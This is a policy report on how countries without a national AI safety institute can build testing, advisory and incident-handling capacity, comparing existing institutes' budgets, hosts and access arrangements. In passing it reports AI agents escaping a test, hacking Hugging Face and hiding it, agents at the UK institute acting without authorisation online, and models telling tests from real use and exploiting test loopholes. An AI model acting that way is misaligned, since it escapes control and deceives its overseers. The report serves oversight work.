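# Building AI safety capacity in countries without a national AI safety institute

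## What an AI safety institute does and which countries lack one

An artificial intelligence (AI) safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and advises the state on their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and on a generous count about a dozen governments now have one. The institutes do much the same work under different names. Britain's has been the AI Security Institute (AISI) since 2025, the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and France's is the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA).

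Most countries have no AI safety institute. Their citizens, banks and ministries still use the same models, which come from foreign firms that their governments do not license and cannot easily question. If a central bank wants to know whether a customer-service chatbot will reveal account details under pressure, or a cybersecurity agency wants to know how much the newest model helps an intruder, no official has the job of finding out. This gap became harder to ignore in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (programs that act on a computer with little supervision) escaped from a test at the American developer OpenAI, hacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide it, as Rough (2026) recounts in *AI safety*. In *A troubling rogue AI incident shows why the U.K. AI Security Institute*, Kahn (2026) called for closer scrutiny of the testers after an incident at the UK institute.

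### Models, tests and access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes with every major release. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting letters, writing software and interpreting images. Governments took up the term "frontier model" at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. One reason they gave was that nobody fully understands what such models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict.

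An AI system is the finished product people use. It combines a model with instructions, filters, data and connected tools, so one model can be used in thousands of systems and behave differently in each.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model or system can do, or how it behaves. For example, to test whether a model could help an amateur break into a company's network, evaluators assemble tasks of rising difficulty, run the model on them under fixed settings, score the results by rules they wrote in advance, and compare the score with that of an earlier model or a human expert. They also have to try hard to make the model do well, which specialists call capability elicitation, since a model that fails because of poor instructions looks safer than it is. In red-teaming, which is less scripted, people or programs try to make a system behave badly, for instance by putting a forbidden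 request inside a story. A trick that gets past the safeguards is called a "jailbreak".

Neither method can prove a model safe. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. As a result, an institute of any size can miss dangerous abilities.

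What testers can learn also depends on model access, meaning what a developer lets outsiders do with a model. Any paying customer can send questions to a released model, and some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download and run it. A government with no institute starts with this same access. Testing an unreleased model, or a model with unpublished weights and its safety filters turned off, normally needs the developer's consent. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, think that being inside government probably helped the first institutes negotiate access, because a company that refuses may later be forced to grant it. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the director of the US institute said all the leading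 developers had committed to work with it on tests.

### The work of an institute

Araujo and colleagues compared the British, American and Japanese institutes. All three were government bodies that relied on technical specialists and limited their work to the safety of advanced models, and none had regulatory powers. An institute of this type cannot fine a developer or ban a product. The European Union's AI Office is the exception among their partners because it enforces the EU's AI Act as well as testing general-purpose models.

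An AI safety institute's main work is evaluating models. The British institute tests new models both before and after release. The results it published in May 2024 covered whether models could assist cyberattacks, offer expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology that could do harm, or carry out sequences of actions in ways that people might struggle to control, and whether users could jailbreak them. The institute also made its testing software, Inspect, publicly available. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues found that only the UK had yet published significant work on concrete evaluations, and that Japan, though one of the three founding countries, planned to draw on other institutes' tests and had announced that it would do no research and development itself.

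Safety institutes do research to develop methods that their testers lack. The British institute, for example, works on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written safety cases, but writing one for AI first requires working out what evidence would count.

Institutes share their findings through guidance and standards. In 2024 the US institute published draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, which advised developers on how to identify likely threats, set thresholds for unacceptable risk and protect a model against theft. More recently, CAISI, which is part of the American standards agency NIST, published draft best practices for automated benchmark evaluations, in which a computer runs and scores standard sets of test questions (NIST, 2026). These documents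 are not binding, but a procurement office in a country without an institute can copy them into a contract the same week they are published.

Advice to government is harder to observe from outside, because much of it is confidential. In one public case, the British government made Jade Leung both vice-chair of the UK institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September 2026, which gives the institute's testers direct access to the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In Germany, proposals would have the new institute regularly assess the situation for all federal departments. The French institute is likewise concerned with informing decisions, and advises evaluators with few resources to establish first what decision a test will inform, for whom, and which result would change the next step.

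The last function is exchange with other countries. The UK institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, share the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including Chile, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, nominated members of the report's expert panel, so this part of the institutes' work already reaches governments without an institute.

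### From two institutes to a network of ten

The British government set up a taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into an institute at the time of the Bletchley Park summit that November. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024.

At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the US and the European Union agreed on the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). They commended public bodies that do safety research, test AI systems or develop guidance, and expressed a "shared ambition" to build an international network. They listed steps they "may" take, including sharing information about models, monitoring harms and incidents, and creating evaluations together.

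The leaders attached this statement to a broader Seoul Declaration. In the UK government's published text, they supported safety institutes "and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies", which means that the founding governments never treated a separate institute as the only acceptable form. A day later, ministers from a wider group of countries, including Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, endorsed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Of these seven countries, only Kenya later joined the network.

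The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul and seemed likely to join, but the US government announced in September that Kenya would take the final place, according to CSIS. In their mission statement, the members described themselves as safety institutes "and government mandated offices" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), so a country could join with a mandated office that had no laboratory.

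In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gave the pace of AI development and the members' long-term priorities as the reasons. The new name drops the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had already done with theirs. The members now have a narrower and perhaps more durable task, which is to try to agree on how to measure advanced AI. Each government decides for itself how to respond to the measurements. Members also keep their national interests in view. For example, NIST wrote in February 2026 that CAISI would use the discussions to advocate for US interests.

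In July 2026, twenty months after its launch, the Network still had the same ten members, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members had just met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, which they wrote for independent evaluators in general. Germany is the most likely to join next, since its joint statements with Britain and France point towards the Network.

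### Four situations

Countries fall into four groups, and the line between the first two, those with a staffed institute and those with a nucleus, is blurred. A staffed institute has people whose main job is to test advanced models or develop the tests. It can be part of another organisation. The American and Japanese institutes both sit inside older agencies, and Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre. A nucleus is an earlier stage, a small team on loan from existing agencies with no legal entity of its own.

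Germany's National Security Council decided on an institute on 8 June 2026. According to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), a ministry spokesperson had reportedly confirmed by early August that a nucleus of the institute was at work, drawing on the federal cybersecurity office for security and the federal network regulator for safety. The formal announcement came on 31 August. The institute's long-term mandate, legal form and location were still undecided.

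Kenya is in the third situation because it has a seat in the Network but few staff to support it. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represented the country at the launch (KBC, *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*). Opoku, in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, describes the envoy's office as a diplomatic mission for new technologies, housed jointly in the presidency and the foreign ministry. Kenya had no law specific to AI when the government launched its *Kenya AI Strategy* (2025). By August 2026 it had a proposed law and a draft policy, but who would control regulation was still unresolved (Capital FM, *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?*, 2026). In early December a Senate committee recommended that the bill wait for a national policy (Whitehead, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*,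 2026). None of these steps appears to have produced a testing team.

The diplomacy has continued regardless. In September Thigo was working with Australia, the UK and others on an AI safety declaration, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). The same month the government signed a cooperation declaration with the American developer Anthropic, days after the company named Kenya in a threat report, according to Whitehead's *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (2026). Opoku presents Kenya as a model for the rest of Africa, and there is a good case for this in terms of influence, since no other African government sits in the Network. But influence doesn't give a country the ability to test models, and an envoy's office has little means of checking what a developer reports about its own product or about threats in the envoy's country.

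The following count takes the 193 member states of the United Nations as its base.

| Situation | Countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Staffed institute | Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US; probably India | 8 or 9, plus the EU's AI Office |
| Nucleus or hosted unit | Germany | 1 known, probably more |
| Network seat with little staff | Kenya | 1 |
| None of these | All others | about 180 |

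The count in the top row could be off by two or three because no official register exists. The closest substitute is the Network's membership list, which doesn't include staff numbers. Australia announced its institute only in November 2025. India, which is not in the Network, announced an institute in January 2025, but it works largely through existing universities and research bodies, so some would put India in the second row. China has an AI Safety Network, but Araujo and colleagues found in 2024 that it had weak links to the government.

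The figure in the second row is almost certainly too low, because small units, such as a three-person team in a telecoms regulator, seldom make international news. Eswatini is a recent borderline case. It has launched an AI standards centre, partly to reduce dependence on outside assessments, as Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. It is not yet clear whether the centre's staff will test advanced models.

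None of these doubts changes the size of the last group much. Twenty-five of its members belong to the European Union and can rely on the AI Office for some of the work, which leaves more than 150 countries with neither a national body nor a comparable regional one. AI use is still low in many of them. Bengio and colleagues estimate that probably under 10 percent of the population used AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America in early 2026, compared with more than half in some other countries. Low use reduces some risks, such as bad advice from a chatbot, but it doesn't protect a local bank from a fraudster or hacker abroad who uses a frontier model to attack it.

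## How existing institutes were set up and what they cost

Most governments that have an AI safety institute placed it inside an existing body, such as a ministry, a standards agency or a university, without passing a law or creating a new agency. This choice has affected how the institute hires, how much it can spend and how easily a new minister can reorganise it. Britain opened a new unit in a ministry, the United States put a centre in its standards agency, and Singapore gave the role to a research centre it already had. Canada and India pay outside research bodies to do much of the work. Germany, the latest to start, has borrowed staff from two existing agencies and put off deciding where to house the institute permanently.

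### A unit inside a British ministry

Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and stayed there as a directorate, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described it in June 2025. A directorate is an internal division of a ministry with no separate legal status. Its main advantage is speed, because a minister can create one with a decision and some money. The institute, which compares its design on its website to "a startup in the government", published its first test results about six months after the Bletchley Park summit.

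The UK institute is also the best funded of those whose budgets are known. In its research plans to 2030, DSIT (2025) gave it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years, which the ministry expected to be enough to maintain current operations. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The announcement doesn't give a period, so the yearly amount is unknown, but even spread over the rest of the decade it would more than reverse the planned cut of £6 million a year.

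The institute's £60 million budget does not include its priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which it lists separately. A government that matched the budget without providing similar computing access would get much less for its money.

In its last annual report before the government broke up the department, DSIT (2026) said the institute had more than 100 technical staff, had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, and had access agreements with the major developers. The department was counting its own activity, and its figures don't show whether any test changed a product. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, which is closer to a result.

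### A centre in the American standards agency

The US government put its institute inside NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and voluntary technical standards. NIST suits the role because its staff already know how to consult an industry and write guidance that companies follow without being forced to, which is most of what a body with no enforcement powers can do.

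Funding has been the US centre's weak point. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from a European think tank, recorded a budget of $10 million for 2024/25 and noted that this depended on a yearly decision in Congress. The centre still gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That is an odd position for a testing body, but it suggests that at least one large developer sees some use in a competent government tester.

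### Research centres and partner institutions

Singapore had a head start because it used an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre opened in June 2022 with a setup grant of S$50 million, and the government made it the country's AI safety institute two years later. CFG noted that by 2024 the Singaporeans had already red-teamed a frontier model, while the EU's AI Office, which had also grown out of older structures, was still looking for a head of its safety unit. So starting from an existing body need not be slow. CFG saw a lack of focus as the drawback, since a centre with a wider remit has to weigh safety work against promoting innovation and the use of AI.

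Canada's institute is a small office in the federal industry ministry, and most of the research is done elsewhere. The 2024 federal budget provided C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year. Part of the money goes to CIFAR, a research organisation in Toronto that funds academics' projects, while the National Research Council, a government laboratory, takes on projects that the government directs. This arrangement gives the government access to professors who would never become civil servants, but much of the work follows an academic timetable. A researcher two years into a grant on detecting deception in models is of limited help to a minister with a question about a model released last week, so the ministry needs staff who can read the research and use it to answer such questions.

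India's electronics and IT ministry announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025 on a hub-and-spoke plan. A small hub within the government's IndiaAI Mission sets the themes, and partner institutions, many of them technical universities, apply to carry out projects on subjects such as bias and deepfake detection. The hub needs few staff and no laboratory. This is probably the cheapest way to start research in a large country with strong universities and little public money for AI safety, and it spreads skills beyond the capital.

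The Indian approach is weak on testing. A developer willing to show an unreleased model to a government wants one secure counterpart with the authority to sign an agreement, and a dozen university groups can't easily fill that role. The cost of the approach is also hard to isolate, because the partners employ many of the people and own much of the equipment. A country that copies it can expect studies, tools and trained graduates, but can't count on a quick assessment of a new model.

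France's institute, INESIA, dates from early 2025. It is a standing arrangement that divides the work among only four public bodies: the cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory LNE and a team of government data scientists. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers it with the economy ministry. Like the German nucleus, it has no legal form of its own, but the French government presents it as the finished institute.

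Japan, South Korea and Australia fit the patterns above with small differences. Japan put its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that already ran cybersecurity and skills programmes. South Korea put its institute in ETRI, a state-funded electronics research institute. Australia decided only in November 2025, when it could study other countries' experience, and chose a unit in its industry department, similar to the original British model.

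### Germany's nucleus

Germany is the most useful example for a government that wants to start before it has settled everything. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that the subject gained wide attention in Germany through a debate over whether attackers could use Anthropic's model Claude Mythos against the country's financial system. The National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers, made its decision on 8 June 2026. Pralle and colleagues think the decision was mainly about what advanced models mean for Germany's cybersecurity.

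The German government opened what it calls a virtual institution before it had a statute, a building or a director. Its core group comes from the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the cybersecurity agency, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates telecommunications and energy networks. Within two months the group was talking to its French and British counterparts and to the AI Office in Brussels, according to a ministry spokesperson.

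Under the formal announcement on 31 August, the institute is to gain more capacity and a broader scope in a second phase. It is to study the opportunities of advanced models as well as the risks, and to share security findings with companies and civil society as well as ministries. There is disagreement about how broad its scope should be. Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, wants a narrow research body that studies the largest threats from frontier models and stays out of regulation. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence would add privacy, human oversight and the use of AI in workplaces, hospitals and policing. Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken all want to host the institute, but Wählisch thinks the choice of city matters far less than the mandate.

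Pralle and colleagues consider pay and legal form together and argue for a GmbH, a limited liability company, owned by the federal government. Germany pays public employees on fixed scales that are generous to administrators by international standards but far below what leading AI developers offer engineers. A GmbH hires under ordinary employment contracts and has its own management and accounts, so it can in principle pay more and decide faster. It could also be more independent of the two regulators that now supply the institute's staff.

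Setting up a company does not by itself remove public pay limits. Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, is a government-owned company, but federal budget rules normally bar bodies funded mainly by government grants from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. SPRIND needed a special law in 2023 to get more freedom. A government that founds a company to pay higher salaries therefore has to change the pay rule too. It also gives up some control, since a minister can't instruct a company's staff as directly as a ministry's, and parliament may find the company's spending harder to follow. Some of that distance is useful for a technical body whose findings ministers may dislike.

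The BSI has said that the new institute will not regulate or police the market, and interest groups want it clearly separate from the BSI and the network regulator so that developers will trust it. For now, though, its staff come from those two agencies, so a developer that shows the nucleus a flaw in an unreleased model may reasonably wonder who else will hear of it. Making the institute a company might solve this problem. The quick start was still probably right, because a separate body would have taken a year or more to open, but the longer the arrangement lasts, the more the government will need written rules on what the nucleus may pass to the regulators around it.

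### Comparing the figures

Lists of institutes and their budgets differ, often because one gives a total and another a yearly sum. CFG's table, for example, has £100 million for Britain with "funding secured until 2030". Dividing that figure by the number of years gives less than a third of the actual yearly budget. The following table gives yearly sums where the totals allow it. A dash means there is no confirmed current figure. None of these institutes can compel a developer to do anything, so the last column lists what each does instead.

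| Country and year | Host | Legal form | Staff | Annual budget | Source of money | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023 | Cabinet Office since July 2026, earlier DSIT | Unit of a ministry | Over 100 technical | £66m in 2025/26, then £60m planned, plus £120m over an unstated period | Government research budget | Voluntary testing, advice |
| US, 2023 | NIST, Commerce Department | Centre in an agency | – | $10m | Congress, year by year | Voluntary testing, guidance |
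| Japan, 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unit of a public agency | – | – | National budget | Guidance |
| Singapore, 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, open since 2022 | University research centre | – | – (S$50m setup grant in 2022) | Government grant | Voluntary testing, research |
| Canada, 2024 | Industry ministry | Unit of a ministry, research partly outside | – | C$10m (2024 plan) | Federal budget | Research, advice |
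| South Korea, 2024 | ETRI | Centre in a state research institute | – | – | National budget | Voluntary testing, research |
| France, 2025 | Prime minister's security secretariat and economy ministry | Arrangement among four public bodies | – | – | Budgets of the members | Evaluation research, advice |
| India, 2025 | IndiaAI Mission | Hub with partner institutions | – | – | National AI programme | Research |
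| Australia, announced 2025 | Industry department | Unit of a ministry | – | – | National budget | Voluntary testing, advice |
| Germany, 2026 | BSI and BNetzA | Nucleus, permanent form undecided | – | – | Existing capacity of the two agencies | Assessment, advice |

Institutes housed in a larger organization seldom publish their own accounts, which helps explain the dashes in the table. A parliament that wants to know what its institute costs may have to ask for the figure. The known budgets vary too much for an average to be useful. The Canadian and US institutes each run on a budget that would fund the British one for about two months or less.

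### Pay and hiring

People with the skills to test a frontier model can usually earn several times a civil servant's salary at the companies that build them. They are also used to fast hiring decisions. The Civil Service Commission, the British civil service regulator, notes in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) that hiring in this field normally takes one week from application to first day. Ordinary civil service recruitment, with a public advertisement, a sift and a panel, can take months.

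The UK institute used a legal exception to deal with the delay. British law requires fair and open competition for civil service posts but lets the Commission exempt an appointment when the needs of the service justify it. In 2024 the institute asked for help, and its ministry argued that the work was urgent and that the skills did not exist elsewhere in government. The Commission then piloted "class approvals", in which it approved a type of role and a way of filling it rather than each person. The institute could hire a small number of people within those limits, provided it put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and reported regularly on how it used the exemption. Once satisfied with the reports, the Commission widened the pilot, and it has since offered the same approach to other organisations. It publishes the exceptions it approves for senior grades.

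Countries with a merit-based civil service could copy this exemption from open competition fairly directly. They would need an independent commission, or something like it, that is willing to refuse exemptions, because without that check officials could easily use them to hire friends.

The institute has departed from the government pay scale for some posts without abandoning it. The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advertisement offered £230,000 to £240,000 a year in 2026, while its *Director AISI* advertisement offered £100,000 to £162,500. On these ranges, the director would earn at least £67,500 less than the chief research officer. That would be unthinkable in many civil services, but good public managers are easier to hire at government rates than people who can lead research on frontier models.

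Even so, the institute pays less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, but still attracts strong candidates. The work must be part of the reason, because few other jobs offer early access to unreleased models from competing companies. A new institute in a country without such access will have less to offer and may need to recruit people with local ties or share staff with a university.

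Hiring from industry can also create conflicts of interest. Jade Leung, one of the British institute's leaders, once led the governance team at OpenAI, and the institute's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They know from experience how the companies work, but an institute staffed this way needs clear rules on shareholdings, which tests a former employee may lead, and when a tester may go back to a developer.

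### Changes of government and ministry

The American centre shows how quickly a small body can become unstable. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from its name and shifted its mission towards national security and competitiveness. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, according to a July report (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the centre still had no permanent head, and the director of NIST was filling in. By then the administration had changed the name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

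Meanwhile, control was moving towards the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news website The Information that three senior officials from the centre would answer to the president's science and cybersecurity chiefs. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both chiefs to co-manage the centre. In November, the Associated Press, citing two former officials, described the new reporting line as informal. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

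Critics fear that politicians will soften or suppress findings that displease the industry. Defenders answer that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre may get more money, but officials abroad who relied on its published tests have already lost a source of information, and the centre had no legal duty to keep publishing.

The British institute has also been through a reorganisation, but it has kept its budget and most of its reputation. In July 2026 a new prime minister broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, argued that DSIT had only just recovered from the disruption of its creation and that moving responsibilities again would bring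 more uncertainty and a loss of focus. The AI institute may well have gained from the change, since it now sits beside the prime minister's AI taskforce. But it had no say in the move, no law prevented it, and the next prime minister can move the institute again.

Closeness to power can also weaken accountability. In a letter to the institute's director on 7 September 2026, the chair of the Business and Trade Committee (2026), a group of members of parliament examining AI and the economy, complained that the committee had asked in July for a meeting and received no confirmation until that week. The date it was offered fell in a recess. The episode was minor, and the institute was changing ministries at the time. Still, a body with no statute has no fixed duty to report to parliament, and the committee had little recourse beyond complaining.

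Wählisch recommends that Germany protect its institute with stable funding, open research priorities and the freedom to publish unwelcome findings. The freedom to publish seems to matter most for other countries. A government can have good reasons to cut a budget, but blocking test results immediately affects everyone who depends on them. At no cost, a founding decree can require the institute to publish results within a fixed period unless a named official gives a security reason in writing.

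### Access by permission

All these institutes depend on developers for access to unreleased models. The UK institute had trouble getting this access at first. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a parliamentary committee found some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, despite their agreement at Bletchley Park. Access later improved, and in June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

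Then, in September, the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The testers regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted, which seems right. The interruption was short, but tests are most useful in the weeks before a release. The institute had done nothing to provoke the request, and its three years of good relations with the companies did not stop them from complying.

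A milder form of dependence is constant. According to Wählisch, a tester who criticises a company too harshly may put later cooperation at risk, while the company can reassure the public by mentioning in its own documents that a government tested the model, without disclosing what the testers found or how the company responded. An institute can limit this by agreeing before the test on what both sides may publish, but it has the least bargaining power with the developers whose models it most wants to see.

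The British institute has the largest known budget of any AI safety institute and still gets access on these terms, so a new institute in a smaller country should expect worse ones. Designing a national institute around early access to foreign models would be unwise. Much useful work does not need early access, because once a model is on sale, anyone can test it in the languages and for the uses that matter locally.

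### Tester or regulator

Even with perfect access, a tester would have no power to act on what it finds. In May 2026 the British MP Anneliese Dodds told a minister in the House of Commons that the institute's analysis had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, and asked whether the voluntary approach was due for review. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that existing law already made a number of those cases illegal and that the government would enforce it. Other authorities can punish some harms after they occur, but none of them could have blocked the product's release because of a test result.

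The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the fullest case for new powers in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The members praised the institute but said its voluntary arrangements cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's. They identified ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a legal right of access to models, independent checks on developers' safety claims, compulsory incident reports, evidence of safety before release, and a power to stop a deployment.

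The tasks on this list are a regulator's work, and the committee did not ask the institute to do them. Committee members noted that the institute is not a regulator and wanted to protect the voluntary cooperation and access to talent that have made its work possible. They argued that a government answerable to parliament should decide which risks society should accept, with researchers to inform it. This supports giving the powers to bodies other than the institute, though the report's summary spreads the task over several kinds of law and does not name one new authority to carry it out.

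The main argument for keeping testing separate from enforcement is that companies will show unfinished models, and admit their weaknesses, to testers who cannot fine them. German interest groups have made this argument for the new institute, and CFG raised the same worry about the EU's AI Office, which both tests and enforces. A second, practical argument is that if a test result can trigger a penalty, the company's lawyers will contest the method, and testers will have to work more slowly to meet a court's standard of proof. Researchers who joined to study new models may also leave if they have to prepare enforcement cases.

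The argument from trust deserves some suspicion, because industry associations have an obvious interest in a tester without enforcement powers. It is also incomplete, because if Araujo and colleagues are right that companies cooperate partly because they fear being compelled later, some prospect of enforcement encourages voluntary testing, provided that the testers are not the enforcers.

The two camps therefore disagree less than they seem to, and the open question is what testers should tell regulators. Wählisch asks the German government to settle which authority can demand a correction, when the BSI, the network regulator or the AI Office must become involved, and when the public should be told of a danger. Companies will show a tester less if it has to report every weakness to a regulator, but a tester that never has to report anything could withhold a serious finding to protect its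 relationship with a company. A sensible rule would probably set a threshold in advance, such as a model giving real help with a biological weapon, above which testers must refer the matter to a regulator and below which they may keep it confidential. The institute's own conduct also needs an outside reviewer, since its agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in July 2026.

Legal powers would also have limited reach. The committee acknowledged that most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction, and it opened a call for evidence on a global convention in 2027. A smaller country has even less influence over what a foreign company builds or releases, but it does control what its own banks, hospitals and ministries may use, and their regulators already have the power to prohibit a product.

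## Deciding which safety functions a country needs of its own

An AI safety institute does several separate jobs. A country without one may badly need some of them, can rely on work done elsewhere for others, and can do without the rest. It can sort them through a stocktake, listing its risks and resources and then deciding on each job. A handful of officials from different ministries could probably produce a rough version in a month or two.

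### Two lists

The first list covers where people in the country use AI and what could go wrong there. Government systems are the obvious place to start because ministries can order their own agencies to answer, though the answers may not be readily available. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sectors, but *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that there is little public information on which agency runs each one, whether it is still in use or how well it works. A useful entry lists the system's supplier, its underlying model, the decision it influences, roughly how many people it affects, and the official who could switch it off.

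Officials need to describe specifically what could go wrong with a system. Between 2019 and 2020, Galdon Clavell's organisation, Eticas, audited a system in an unnamed Latin American country that scored 3.9 million children for risk. Its reported performance was 0.94, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is a coin toss. But the event the model predicted, a child's separation from the family, happened to only about 3 children in 1,000, so most of that score came from correctly ranking children who were never in danger. At the threshold that triggered an alert, the system missed roughly one in four of the children who were separated. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its developers had left that age group out of the training data. For a system like this, writing "may miss children at risk, and caseworkers may trust it too much" is far more useful than writing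 "may be inaccurate", because it gives someone specific problems to check.

The list also needs to include attacks from abroad, such as scam calls made with a cloned voice, because an inventory of local systems will not show them.

The second list records which bodies and skills already exist. It should say which authorities can demand a company's records, who answers the phone at the cybersecurity agency at night, which university groups have run an evaluation, and who can judge answers in the country's smaller languages. Names are more useful than organisation charts, because a unit with "AI" in its title may have nobody who has tested a model. It also helps to record who the skilled people report to. Tom Barraclough, founder of New Zealand's Brainbox Institute, said in *What could NZ do better as the clouds of AI apocalypse circle* (Manhire, 2026) that some New Zealand public servants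 were doing extraordinary things with AI, but that he could not point to a member of parliament able to keep up with it.

### What readiness assessments leave out

Some governments have already done part of this work. In 2023 UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, published its Readiness Assessment Methodology to help countries apply its recommendation on AI ethics. It is a long questionnaire in five parts, covering law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. A national team answers with statistics and descriptions, for example on data protection law, university AI courses and internet access. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, published in 2024, scores 174 economies on digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation, and regulation and ethics. It uses existing statistics, so a government only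 has to look up its score.

Officials should reuse any completed UNESCO questionnaire, which will fill much of the second list but help less with the first. Galdon Clavell and Magaard object that readiness assessments evaluate whole countries and never examine the systems people use. The assessments can also miss a government's inability to judge the risks of advanced models. A country with a sound privacy law, fast broadband and plenty of engineering graduates could do well on both instruments even if nobody in its government could say whether a model released last month makes its banks easier to steal from.

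Four extra questions would cover most of what is missing:

- Which frontier models do ministries, banks and hospitals depend on, and through which suppliers?
- Who could run a published test on one of those models within a week?
- If a foreign institute or a developer sent a warning, who would receive it, and could that person act?
- What would stop working if a supplier withdrew its model or the country lost its internet cables?

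The last of these resembles a question Barraclough wants New Zealand to ask about its own computing capacity. Countries can easily neglect it because a withdrawal harms people even when every model behaves as intended.

### A rule for sorting

With both lists complete, officials can put four questions to each function.

1. Does the harm depend on local language, law or infrastructure?
2. Can the country obtain another body's finding, and trust it?
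3. Must the answer come within hours?
4. Does acting on the answer need legal power?

A country should keep a function at home if it requires urgent answers or the authority to give orders, because a foreign institute has no duty to answer urgently and no authority to give orders in another country. If the function requires neither, the country can rely on a trustworthy finding where one is available. If there is no such finding and the harm is local, the country should share the work with others that have the same language or systems, or do it alone if there are none. If the harm is much the same everywhere and nobody will supply a finding, the country should leave the work undone and record that decision.

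Functions rarely fall under one heading as a whole, so the table separates the parts where the answers differ.

| Function | Local harm? | Outside finding? | Within hours? | Legal power? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Mostly no | For some released models | Rarely | No | Rely on published results, leave unreleased models |
| Local-language tests | Yes | Seldom | No | No | Share, or do at home if no other country speaks the language |
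| Checks on government AI | Yes | No | Rarely | Yes | Do at home |
| Incident handling | Often | For technical analysis | Yes | Often | Do at home, borrow the analysis |
| Advice to ministers | Yes | For the facts, not the judgement | Sometimes | No | Do at home with a small team |
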